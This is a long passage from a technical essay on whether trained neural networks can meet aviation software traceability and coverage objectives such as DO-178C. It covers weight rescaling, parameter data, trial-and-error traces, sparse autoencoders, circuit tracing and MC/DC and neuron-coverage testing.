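The first two terms give the average of the readings and the other two give half the distance between them. For readings of 5 and 3, that is 4 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. If someone disconnects the first neuron in R, the output falls to 1 whether the readings are 5 and 3 or 3 and 5. Both cases depend on that neuron, which is a small example of the sharing described in the fourth premise. In a hand-written program with one branch for each case, damage to the line `Out := A` affects only inputs where A is larger.

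The individual weights are even less fixed than the neurons. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. The first neuron of P has incoming weights of 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. If these become 100, −100 and 0.01, then for readings of 5 and 3 the neuron outputs 200, which contributes 200 × 0.01 = 2 as before. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A requirement about behaviour therefore cannot explain why a particular weight is 0.37. Rescaling affects understanding less than the difference between P and Q does, because a rescaled neuron still switches on for exactly the same inputs.

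Programmers have the same freedom with ordinary code. They could meet the temperature requirement with an if-then-else, or with `Out := (A + B + abs (A - B)) / 2`, which is R written in Ada. Nobody considers this an obstacle to tracing, because the programmer chooses one version, a low-level requirement can record the choice, and a reviewer can ask about it. An engineer could also choose P and set its seven weights by hand. The engineer could then write down each neuron's purpose, and P would be as traceable as any program. Cheng and colleagues' complaint about layers of neurons is therefore slightly misplaced. A layered network can have good traces if a person designed its neurons, but it loses them when training selects one of P, Q, R and countless others without recording a reason.

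### Whether weights could count as configuration data

Developers can still trace the code that runs a network to requirements, such as a specification for a library of matrix operations. This does little to trace the network's behaviour to requirements, because the same code will run a pedestrian detector or an altitude adviser, depending on which weights it loads. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the code's control flow is very simple and that the arrays of numbers determine the behaviour.

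Aviation already has rules for numerical data stored separately from a program. For example, an aircraft may carry a file that records how many fuel pumps it has, kept separate so that engineers can change the file or the program without changing the other. DO-178C calls the contents of such a file parameter data items. A proposed certification memorandum from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the "configuration files" that regulators had in mind before DO-178C introduced the term. These files turn functions on or off, adapt calculations to the aircraft, or supply data for them. Each has its own part number and its own design assurance level, which depends on the harm that wrong or missing data could do. A file of neural network weights fits this description fairly well.

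Verifying the file is difficult. Pothon explains that high-level requirements define the structure and attributes of the data and, where applicable, the values. Developers must show that the program can handle every value within the permitted limits and copes with badly formed files. They must also show that the file contains nothing unintended and that its values are correct and consistent. A reviewer can check an entry such as `Pump_Count = 2` by looking at the aircraft, but has nothing comparable to check a weight of 0.37 against. The rescaling example shows that 37 could be just as correct if another weight changed to match.

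Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this approach. DO-178C would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they consider practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks that people cannot read. Their objection depends partly on size, so it is weaker for a small network with a few named inputs, where a mathematical analysis might cover every case. Treating the weights as data is still of some use for a large network, because it ensures that each aircraft has the right file and that nobody has altered it, but it does not explain why the file contains those values.

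### Comparison with generated code

Regulators also accept automatically generated code. An engineer can draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks, which a program called a code generator turns into source code. According to Pothon, developers can gain confidence in this code either by verifying it or by qualifying the generator, which means collecting evidence about the tool itself, with a rigour that depends on how critical the software is. Training a neural network is also an automatic transformation, so it might seem to deserve the same treatment.

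Both methods need a description of the correct output. If a diagram contains a block that adds two signals, the code should contain a line that adds two variables, and an inspector can check this. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that people can inspect ordinary generated code this way but deny that they can inspect a network this way. Qualifying the training program does not help much either. Its requirement would be something like "reduce the loss on the training data", and a flawless training program could meet it and still produce function B from the braking example, which ignores an obstacle 25 metres away.

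Dmitriev and colleagues use the comparison differently, putting the trained network in the place of the diagram. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, allows system engineers to supply a model from which software engineers write code. Because a trained network specifies every multiplication, it is detailed enough for this purpose and meets the definition of a low-level requirement. Training then happens on the system side, before software development begins, and engineers can trace each operation in the code to an operation in the network.

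This restores the lower half of the chain, but the upper half, from the network to the high-level requirement, is still missing. Dmitriev and colleagues concede that developers cannot meet the traceability objectives there. They avoid the problem by limiting their proposal to Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects and for which DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a later analysis of a network that reads airport signs, aimed for Level C, one level higher, and found it practically infeasible to identify the network's derived requirements directly.

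A neural network can qualify for the Level D exemption whether or not anyone can understand it. According to Pothon, the exemption's main benefit is that developers can use commercial software whose suppliers do not provide designs or source code. A network qualifies on the same terms, since nobody has to examine its internals if a failure would do little harm. The exemption would not suit a network that could cause an accident.

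### Merging the two levels of requirements

If low-level requirements are the obstacle, developers might try to do without them. DO-178C permits a single level of requirements when programmers can write the code directly from it. Those requirements then have to meet the objectives for both high-level and low-level requirements.

Regulators have seen this permission misused. In 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group drawn from the aviation authorities, published a position paper called CAST-15 about companies that had merged the two levels. Some had put all their requirements into one document without marking the level of each, left out the traces between the levels, and failed to identify the derived requirements that the safety assessors needed to see. Some discovered late in a project that they could not show compliance and had to repeat work. CAST-15 was never official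 policy, but FAQ #81, an official answer published alongside DO-178C, repeats its main advice against merging. EASA removed its own section on the subject because FAQ #81 had clarified it.

Merging levels of requirements works only if the resulting single level is detailed enough to write code from. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague for this, while the ACAS Xu tables are detailed enough, but a programmer would use them to write a lookup program, and nobody wrote the network's weights from them line by line. A developer could still declare a single requirement and tag all 850 weights and biases of a small layer with it. The traces would then be complete in both directions, because every weight would have a requirement and the requirement would have an implementation. But they would be useless to a reviewer, because a weight that caused unwanted behaviour would have the same tag as all the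 others.

### Tags without understanding

That example supports the more basic objection that a trace is only a record. An engineer can put LLR-17 beside the wrong line, and the tag will look the same. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that a trace is not a formal justification and that tags are easy to produce for the sake of form. If a program can be fully traced without anyone understanding it, a lack of traces does not prove that a network is unsafe.

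Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, because the layers, neurons, weights and lines of code are not design choices that anyone could trace to specific requirements. He proposes that developers instead show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

Tags are not valuable in themselves, as the objection says. They are useful because a reviewer can read the requirement and the code they link and judge whether the two agree. Anyone who compares LLR-17 with a line that uses `and` instead of `or` will see the mistake. Aravantinos and Diehl consider an automatic scheme in which the training software links each weight to the examples that influenced it most. These links could be perfectly accurate and still be of little use, because a reviewer could not interpret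 the weight, and better record-keeping would not change that.

Cofer's alternative would replace part of what traces do. Evidence that a network has no unintended behaviour would take the place of the search for code that nobody asked for, and tests can reveal a forgotten requirement. Neither shows why each part of the implementation is there. The importance of this gap depends on whether understandability is a goal in itself, as Cheng and colleagues treat it, or only a means to correctness. A practical argument for their view is that a reviewer who can read the parts may notice a hazard that no requirement covers, as with the stuck test switch.

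### Tracing the training process

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that reviewers cannot read the weights, and they propose to trace how developers produced them. The training dataset, the network's architecture and the learning configuration replace low-level requirements and software architecture. They trace the human-written code and the trained weights in place of source code. They also want each set of weights linked to the exact version of the dataset used to train it, because teams easily lose track of this. Gariel and colleagues built tools for a similar purpose, which keep every version of a dataset so that a team can reconstruct it later, along with the source and labels of each image.

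After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out whether the training data contained any similar scenes and who labelled them. The substitutes also satisfy the wording of DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements. But low-level requirements are also meant to give a reviewer something to compare with the code. A reviewer who has the dataset, the configuration and the weights can only rerun the training and check whether it produces the same weights. That would confirm where the weights came from, but not that they meet the high-level requirement.

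Aravantinos and Diehl suggest "trial-and-error traces" for the choice of architecture and configuration. Engineers make these choices by trying something, measuring the result and trying again, so they can justify a version only by showing that it beats the one before. Developers would define a single metric, keep every version of the network, and link each new version to its predecessor and the predecessor's score. The metric should reflect the function. For instance, it could treat mistaking a car for a pedestrian as acceptable but not the reverse.

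The table illustrates this with an invented pedestrian detector. The metric is a penalty, so lower is better. It adds one point for each car that the network mistakes for a pedestrian and 20 points for each pedestrian it misses. The last column shows the penalty if a missed pedestrian adds only 5 points.

| Version | Change | Pedestrians missed | Cars taken for pedestrians | Penalty (20 points per miss) | Penalty (5 points per miss) |
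|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting network | 12 | 40 | 280 | 100 |
| 2 | One more layer | 9 | 70 | 250 | 115 |
| 3 | Smaller step size | 7 | 90 | 230 | 125 |

With 20 points per miss, each change improved the network and the history justifies version 3, but with 5 points, each change made it worse. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore require developers to check the whole chain again if they change the metric. From the table, a reviewer can sensibly ask why a missed pedestrian should count as much as 20 false alarms. The table also shows the limits of the method, because it gives a reason for adding a layer but not for anything the layer does. Version 3 could behave dangerously in a new way that the metric does not measure. Small gains may also be luck, since the random seed alone changes a network's score a little, and a trace with only one run of each version cannot show this.

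Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could also cheat by submitting only the final network and claiming that it was their first attempt. Regulators could require every history to start from a network on an approved list of simple ones, but a developer could then link the final network directly to one of those and hide everything in between. Regulators could also limit the size of each change, for example to one extra layer. But some designs work only after several layers are added, and the smaller versions are all equally bad, so honest developers would have no improvements to record. Aravantinos and Diehl leave this problem unsolved.

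These loopholes are more serious than the possibility of a false tag in ordinary code. Conventional traces describe the finished product, so a reviewer can discover a false tag by reading the line of code beside it. Trial-and-error traces rely on the development history as the justification, and a reviewer could not tell from the final weights that a developer had invented that history.

The reviewers who rejected the paper in 2019 disagreed about this part. One called the link between versions and metric values an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. Another complained that the idea took up about half a page, with many statements about what a metric should be like but no actual metric or evaluation. This criticism seems fair, because without a trial nobody knows whether reading such a history would help reviewers catch more faults.

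The scheme also does not cover some common ways of building networks. Aravantinos and Diehl assume a fixed dataset, although they note that developers of self-driving cars collect new data continually. Suppliers may be unwilling to share a full history of their experiments because it could reveal trade secrets. Developers also often start from a network that someone else trained for another purpose, such as the BiT image model, and adapt it to their own task. The early stages of such a network have no connection to the final requirement, and Aravantinos and Diehl concede that their traces do not cover them.

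## Tracing neurons and learned features to meanings

Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing the lost requirement tags with links from neurons to features. A reviewer might then learn, for example, that neuron 12 is for "a vehicle on the left". In their lane-change study, they found that available methods, such as deconvolution, could only partly provide these links. Deconvolution works backwards from a neuron's activity to the image pattern that caused it. They set no criteria for when a set of links would be good enough.

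### What a link to a feature has to show

A label such as "neuron 12: vehicle on the left" could stand in for a requirement tag only if it met four conditions:

1. **Correct name.** The neuron switches on for vehicles on the left and not also for crash barriers.
2. **Cause.** The network uses the neuron to keep the car in its lane. It is not enough for the neuron to be active whenever something else does so.
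3. **Completeness.** The named features account for all of the network's behaviour, so no unlisted feature can move the car.
4. **New inputs.** The name and the effect stay the same on roads that nobody has tested.

A reviewer can get most of this from ordinary source code by reading it, because the code specifies what the program does for every input. A neuron in the first layer of the lane-change network also has an exact description that holds for every input. The neuron switches on when a weighted sum of 84 named inputs exceeds a threshold. But a reviewer who reads the 84 weights still cannot tell whether the sum is a sensible thing to compute. A label such as "vehicle on the left" is easy to judge, but it describes the neuron only approximately, and someone has to measure how accurate it is.

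### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Some neurons have clear meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons in its early layers that detect curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. An accurate label for a polysemantic neuron might be "wheelchairs, or frost, or road signs", which gives a reviewer little to check.

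The leading explanation is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction (a particular combination of neuron values) instead of a single neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features because the features cannot each have their own neuron.

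Elhage and colleagues studied this in a tiny network that squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose there are three features, a wheelchair, a traffic cone and a horse, and only two stored numbers. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

wheelchair = (1, 0), cone = (−0.5, 0.87), horse = (−0.5, −0.87)

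To recover a feature, the network multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. For example, a wheelchair alone is stored as (1, 0), which gives 1 for the wheelchair and −0.5 for each of the other features. ReLU then changes the negative values to 0. The table uses b = 0 and treats each feature as either present (1) or absent (0).

| In the picture | Stored numbers | Recovered wheelchair, cone, horse |
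|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cone | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Horse | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wheelchair and cone | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither stored number has a name of its own. The first depends on all three features and the second on the cone and the horse. The triangle would also work just as well after any rotation, which would change both numbers. (In layers that apply ReLU to each neuron, features have some incentive to line up with neurons, but they often don't.)

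Training favours the triangle when features are rare. The alternative is to give the wheelchair and the cone a number each and drop the horse, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever a horse appears. If each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of pictures, the average error is 0.05 for dropping the horse and about 0.004 for the triangle. If each appears in half of the pictures, the triangle is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.50. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. With five features and two stored numbers, a network kept only the two most important features when all of them were common, but kept all five when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

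In the last row of the table, all three features appear together and the network loses all of them. This should worry a safety engineer because the combination is so rare that the failure barely changes the average loss. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks, so the result is a reason to test rare combinations, not a prediction that they will fail.

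### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, engineers can search for the directions instead of labelling neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the internal values of the first:

1. They run the original network on many inputs and record the list of values h at one layer.
2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list, z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), often with 32 times as many entries.
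3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original values as ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one direction, and so one candidate feature.
4. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. A variant called TopK instead keeps only the k largest entries.
5. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and gives it a name.
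6. Engineers switch the feature off and see how the output changes.

An ideal SAE trained on the stored numbers in the triangle would find its three directions, and a reviewer could then label them correctly.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vision networks as well as language models. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a network that classifies photographs of aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of an aircraft, and Sharma tested some of them by suppressing the feature or blurring the matching patch of the image. Some features still had more than one meaning, and they located things only coarsely. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more favourable results, with meaningful features in every model it examined, and uses these features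 to steer an image generator and to classify unfamiliar kinds of image. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the method to end-to-end driving models, which are closer to the networks Cheng and colleagues had in mind.

### Following features through a network

An SAE lists the features at one layer but does not show how they affect the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for tracing those effects in language models. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of ordinary neurons.

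The researchers first train a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates what an MLP does instead of rebuilding its values. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to name. Then, for one chosen prompt, they add a correction to each layer so that it matches the original exactly, and they freeze the attention layers at their values on that prompt.

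After this, each active feature affects later ones linearly. The strength of a link is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. In an invented example, the feature "say a number ending in 5" receives 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 from a "6 + 9" feature, 0.2 from a feature for the equals sign and 0.5 from a correction. The correction makes up a fifth of the 2.5 total, and that fifth is unexplained because corrections have no names or causes in the graph. The researchers remove the weaker links, group similar features by hand, and check the result by suppressing features in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", they found one set of features that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that looked up its last digit.

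*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to image generators. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of the generation process, not a whole picture.

### Whether the names and causes are right

Addition is a good test of whether a feature has been named correctly, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when the feature switches on. Before doing this, Ameisen and colleagues had looked at example texts and mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They made numerous such mistakes. Nobody can list every possible street scene, so a similar mistake about a pedestrian feature could go unnoticed.

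Standard scores do not settle the matter either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones that had part of the network fixed at random values or kept close to them. The comparison used the internal values of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
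| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations fit features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precision of edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A developer who submitted a score of 0.90 as evidence of correct names would have shown very little, since a partly random method scores 0.87. This does not prove that trained features are meaningless, because one of the handicapped designs let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to learn something.

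The evidence on causes is somewhat better, because researchers can intervene. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in their graphs, finding a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The method is therefore least reliable over the full route from input to output, which is what requirements cover.

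A transcoder can also reproduce a network's output while misrepresenting how the network computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy network whose logic the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links, a result favored by the usual penalty for active features. If one of the intermediate steps were faulty, a reviewer would not find it in the explanation.

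### How much is missing

Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their small test model chose the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of cases. They had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. They also scored how much of each graph came from features and how much from unexplained corrections. A graph they present as representative scored 0.80 on a measure that gives partial credit and 0.61 on one that rewards complete paths. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.902 and 0.617 for a newer design tested on 100 prompts, although a single graph from a different model allows only a rough comparison. On the first measure, about a tenth of the influence in the newer design still comes from unexplained corrections, and a reviewer would not accept a program with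 a tenth of its code untagged.

An SAE's list of features can be incomplete even when its reconstruction looks good. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data, made by combining 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. A wheelchair in a street scene is a rare feature, so an SAE could miss it.

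Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network may also produce different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with the same data and changed only the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on a smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the others, and many of the unmatched features had sensible explanations. Two auditors could therefore examine identical weights and submit largely different accounts without either being obviously wrong.

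Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a milder conclusion after training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did much less harm than removing stable ones, even when only a quarter as many stable ones were removed. The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the network's internal space. Part of the disagreement with Paulo and Belrose probably comes from the size of the SAEs. Those of Gerasimov and colleagues had about 16,000 features instead of 131,000, and Paulo and Belrose had found that features reappear less often across runs in larger SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a looser rule for matching features.

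Their result suggests auditors could rely on the stable features and treat the rest as provisional. However, they measured harm by the average error in predicting the next word, and a feature that matters in one scene in a million hardly affects that average.

### What happens on new inputs

A circuit graph describes one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input the researchers built it for, because the corrections are specific to that input. The corrections also dominate on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an unexplained correction, and they could not trace why the model refused.

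Explanations can be unstable even for familiar inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that changes to the input with little effect on its meaning could replace the dominant features in five families of language model. An explanation such as "vehicle on the left" would be of little use if a slightly different picture gave another explanation for the same output. They also calculate a proven upper limit on how far an explanatory network can depart from the original on adversarial inputs, and train explanatory networks to lower that limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention on a single input to a small range around it. A search over 450 combinations of example and range size found no counterexample in two small language models, although the method relies partly on sampling. Both approaches cover only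 a neighbourhood of known inputs, which is much smaller than an operational design domain.

### Certificates for parts of a network

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches a certificate, a file of checkable evidence, to a block extracted from a language model. A block consists of an attention layer and its MLP. The certificate records the model, the prompts used, the size of the errors and the share of cases in which the extracted block matches the original within a set tolerance. It also contains hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. A third party can rerun the prompts and confirm every figure.

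In the experiments, "extracted" means only that Andric copied each block's weights into a standard format without simplifying them, so the errors came only from numerical differences between two programs running the same calculation. As expected, a copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model, predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. The certificates cover a finite set of prompts, here ten stress prompts with 251 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and guarantee nothing about other prompts. They also don't show what the weights mean, as Andric acknowledges.

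BlockCert includes a machine-checked theorem that could in principle extend the result to all inputs. If each block i has an error of at most εᵢ and can magnify a difference in its input by at most some factor, then the total error is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the factors of all later blocks. For TinyLlama, the calculated factors are between about 160,000 and 600,000. At 180,000, a single block could turn an error of 0.0066 into one of about 1,200, but the largest error Andric observed was 2.13. The theorem also requires εᵢ to hold for every input, and Andric measured it only on the prompts.

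A regulator could use the format. Researchers could submit a list of named features in the same way, with the inputs, the test results and a hash that ties the analysis to the exact weights in the aircraft. That would make the evidence repeatable, but it would still have to meet the four conditions.

### Audit evidence and certification credit

An auditor can use an incomplete explanation. Suppose an SAE reveals that a pedestrian detector relies on a feature for painted crossings. Engineers can photograph people away from crossings, confirm that the detector misses them, and correct the training data. The finding is useful even if the SAE missed nine-tenths of the other features, because the photographs prove the fault independently of the SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly suggests that engineers could use these methods to isolate the components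 responsible when a network fails a robustness check. It also cautions that extracted features may lack a clear connection to human concepts.

In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that assurance in practice often amounts to testing on held-out data, and that this cannot be enough. It therefore applies interpretability methods to a network that locates key points in images during landing, so that engineers can monitor the features between input and output.

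Certification credit is a stronger claim because it means that an authority accepts a piece of evidence as meeting an objective, and the traceability objectives concern every requirement and every part of the code. An auditor's failure to find a dangerous feature with an SAE cannot support such a claim, because the SAE may have missed one, and the artificial data suggest that it misses rare features most often. Test campaigns are also incomplete and still receive credit, but they measure the network directly. Whether a feature shows up in an audit also depends on the SAE, and current scores barely separate a good SAE from a partly random one.

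On present evidence, authorities should take seriously any hazard that these methods uncover, but give little weight to a failure to find one. Such a failure could first come to carry more weight for small networks with named inputs, where researchers can check a feature against every relevant case, as they did with addition. For larger networks, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still lists separating causes from correlations and scaling the methods to frontier models as open problems.

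### Explanations for developers and for operators

All these methods are for developers, reviewers and accident investigators, who have days or weeks to study a network. A pilot or driver needs a different kind of explanation, and EASA's guidance treats the two audiences separately. When the fuel warning lights up, the pilot wants to know whether the cause is low fuel or a failed pump, and has no use for LLR-17. A circuit graph would be useless in a cockpit because it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, even after pruning.

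An explanation for an operator need not describe the inside of the network. A collision-avoidance display could show "traffic ahead, closing fast" beside the advice to turn left, and compute those words directly from the sensor readings. The message would help the pilot judge the advice, and it would be true even if the network had chosen left for some other reason. Because the message does not depend on how the network chose, it is not evidence that the network works properly, and a developer should not offer it as such. A plausible message could also make wrong advice more convincing to the operator.

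Monitoring could connect the two kinds of explanation. If developers of a landing network found features that reliably respond to runway markings, the system could warn the crew when those features responded weakly but the network still reported a position with high confidence. The crew would need only the warning, but the developers would first have to show that the features were labelled correctly and that the labels remained accurate in fog, at night and at airports missing from the training data.

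## Implementation correctness by testing

A reviewer who cannot understand a network can still run it and compare its outputs with the requirements. This works as well for a trained network as for hand-written code, if somebody knows the right output for each test. Deciding when there are enough tests is harder. For ordinary software, engineers use structural coverage to find code that none of the tests ran.

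In the fuel software with the untagged `Ground_Test` line, for example, tests written from LLR-17 would never set `Ground_Test` to true, because the requirement doesn't mention it. The coverage report would then list `Warn := False` as unexecuted, and a reviewer would ask what that line was for.

### The MC/DC dilemma

Cheng and colleagues argued that MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, fails for neural networks because it is either too easy to satisfy or intractable, depending on the activation function. The arctangent has no branches, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. A ReLU neuron contains an if-then-else, so the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their largest lane-change network had 240 neurons, in four layers of 60. If each can be on or off, there are 2²⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10⁷².

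The claim about the arctangent is right, but the claim about ReLU is wrong. The exponential number applies to path coverage, a much stricter measure that requires a test for every route through a program. MC/DC requires only that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome, and a ReLU neuron is a decision with one condition, whether its sum is positive. The tests therefore need to switch each neuron on at least once and off at least once. The first test produces one of these two outcomes for each of the 240 neurons. Even if each remaining outcome needed its own test, 241 tests would be enough, assuming that every neuron can be switched both ways.

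An engineer who measures coverage on the source code needs fewer still. A programmer would normally write the ReLU step for a whole layer as a loop:

```
for I in Z'Range loop
   if Z (I) > 0.0 then Y (I) := Z (I); else Y (I) := 0.0; end if;
end loop;
```

All the neurons share one `if` statement, so any input that switches some of them on and others off covers both of its outcomes. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input achieved full code coverage for most of the networks they tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that one test case can give 100 per cent structural coverage.

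| What the tests must cover | Tests for 240 ReLU neurons |
|---|---|
| The shared `if` in the source code | Usually 1 |
| Both outcomes of every neuron | At most 241 |
| Every combination of neurons on and off | Up to 1.8 × 10⁷² |

Cheng and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds after this correction, because the feasible kinds of coverage reveal very little. Function B from the braking example has four ReLU neurons and does not brake for an obstacle 25 metres away. Two tests, at 0 and 40 metres, turn each neuron on once and off once. Only ReLU(40 − d) is on at 0 metres, and only the other three are on at 40 metres. Both outputs are correct, so B passes a test set that achieves full MC/DC at the level of neurons.

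Covering every on-off combination of neurons would not guarantee finding the fault either. Between 0 and 40 metres, B's neurons produce only five combinations, and tests at 0, 21, 29, 35 and 40 metres cover them all. The output is 0.075 too low at 21 and 29 metres and correct at the other three distances. If the requirement allows an error of 0.1, B passes these tests too, although its error at 25 metres is 0.375.

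Coverage doesn't prove hand-written code correct either. But a programmer who wanted different behaviour around 25 metres would probably write a separate branch for it, and the coverage report would show that the tests at 0 and 40 metres had missed that branch. B has no such branch, and the three neurons that cause the fault are also on at 40 metres, where their contributions cancel out.

### Coverage measures for neurons

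Researchers have tried to design measures that suit networks better. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC = (number of neurons with an output above t in some test) / (total number of neurons)

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. Each neuron must be active in at least one test, but it does not have to be inactive in any.

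Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a program that generates tests with high neuron coverage. It starts with an ordinary input and several networks trained for the same task. It then changes the input in small steps, much as training changes the weights, to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. If the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the test. For example, slightly darkening a road photograph made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. Across 15 networks, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find each error, and its tests had on average 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

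The errors are real, but the program searched for disagreement as well as coverage, so finding them does not show that coverage helped. A developer could also get almost any coverage figure by choosing the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured the coverage of unaltered images in eight networks. Average coverage was 86 per cent with a threshold of 0, 23 per cent with 0.2 and 1.2 per cent with 0.75. A developer could not work out which threshold to use from the requirements for a pedestrian detector.

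According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun and colleagues found that a few inputs could easily reach 100 per cent neuron coverage and still miss several kinds of incorrect behaviour. They therefore followed MC/DC more closely in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. Their sign-sign coverage requires two tests for each pair of a condition neuron and a decision neuron. Between the two tests, both neurons in the pair must switch on or off, while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its on or off state. Three other versions replace one or both switches with changes in value.

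This is much more demanding than neuron coverage but feasible for a small network. Four layers of 60 neurons each have 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 pairs between adjacent layers, so at two tests per pair, 21,600 tests would be enough if suitable inputs exist. For large networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the rule to groups of neurons instead of single ones.

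The comparison with MC/DC is weaker than it looks. Suppose two neurons, u and v, feed a decision neuron that computes v − 1 and ignores u.

| Test | u | v | Decision neuron's sum | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (on) | 0.5 (on) | −0.5 | off |
| 2 | 0 (off) | 3 (on) | 2 | on |

Between the tests, u switches, v stays on and the decision switches, so the rule counts the effect of u as covered, although u has no effect. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition that stays true cannot have changed the outcome, but a neuron that stays on can, because its value can still change, for example from 0.5 to 3.

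Other measures divide each neuron's outputs more finely. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that splits the range of values each neuron had in training into k sections and checks whether the tests reach every section. With ten sections per neuron, the tests would have to cover 2,400 sections in the lane-change network.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

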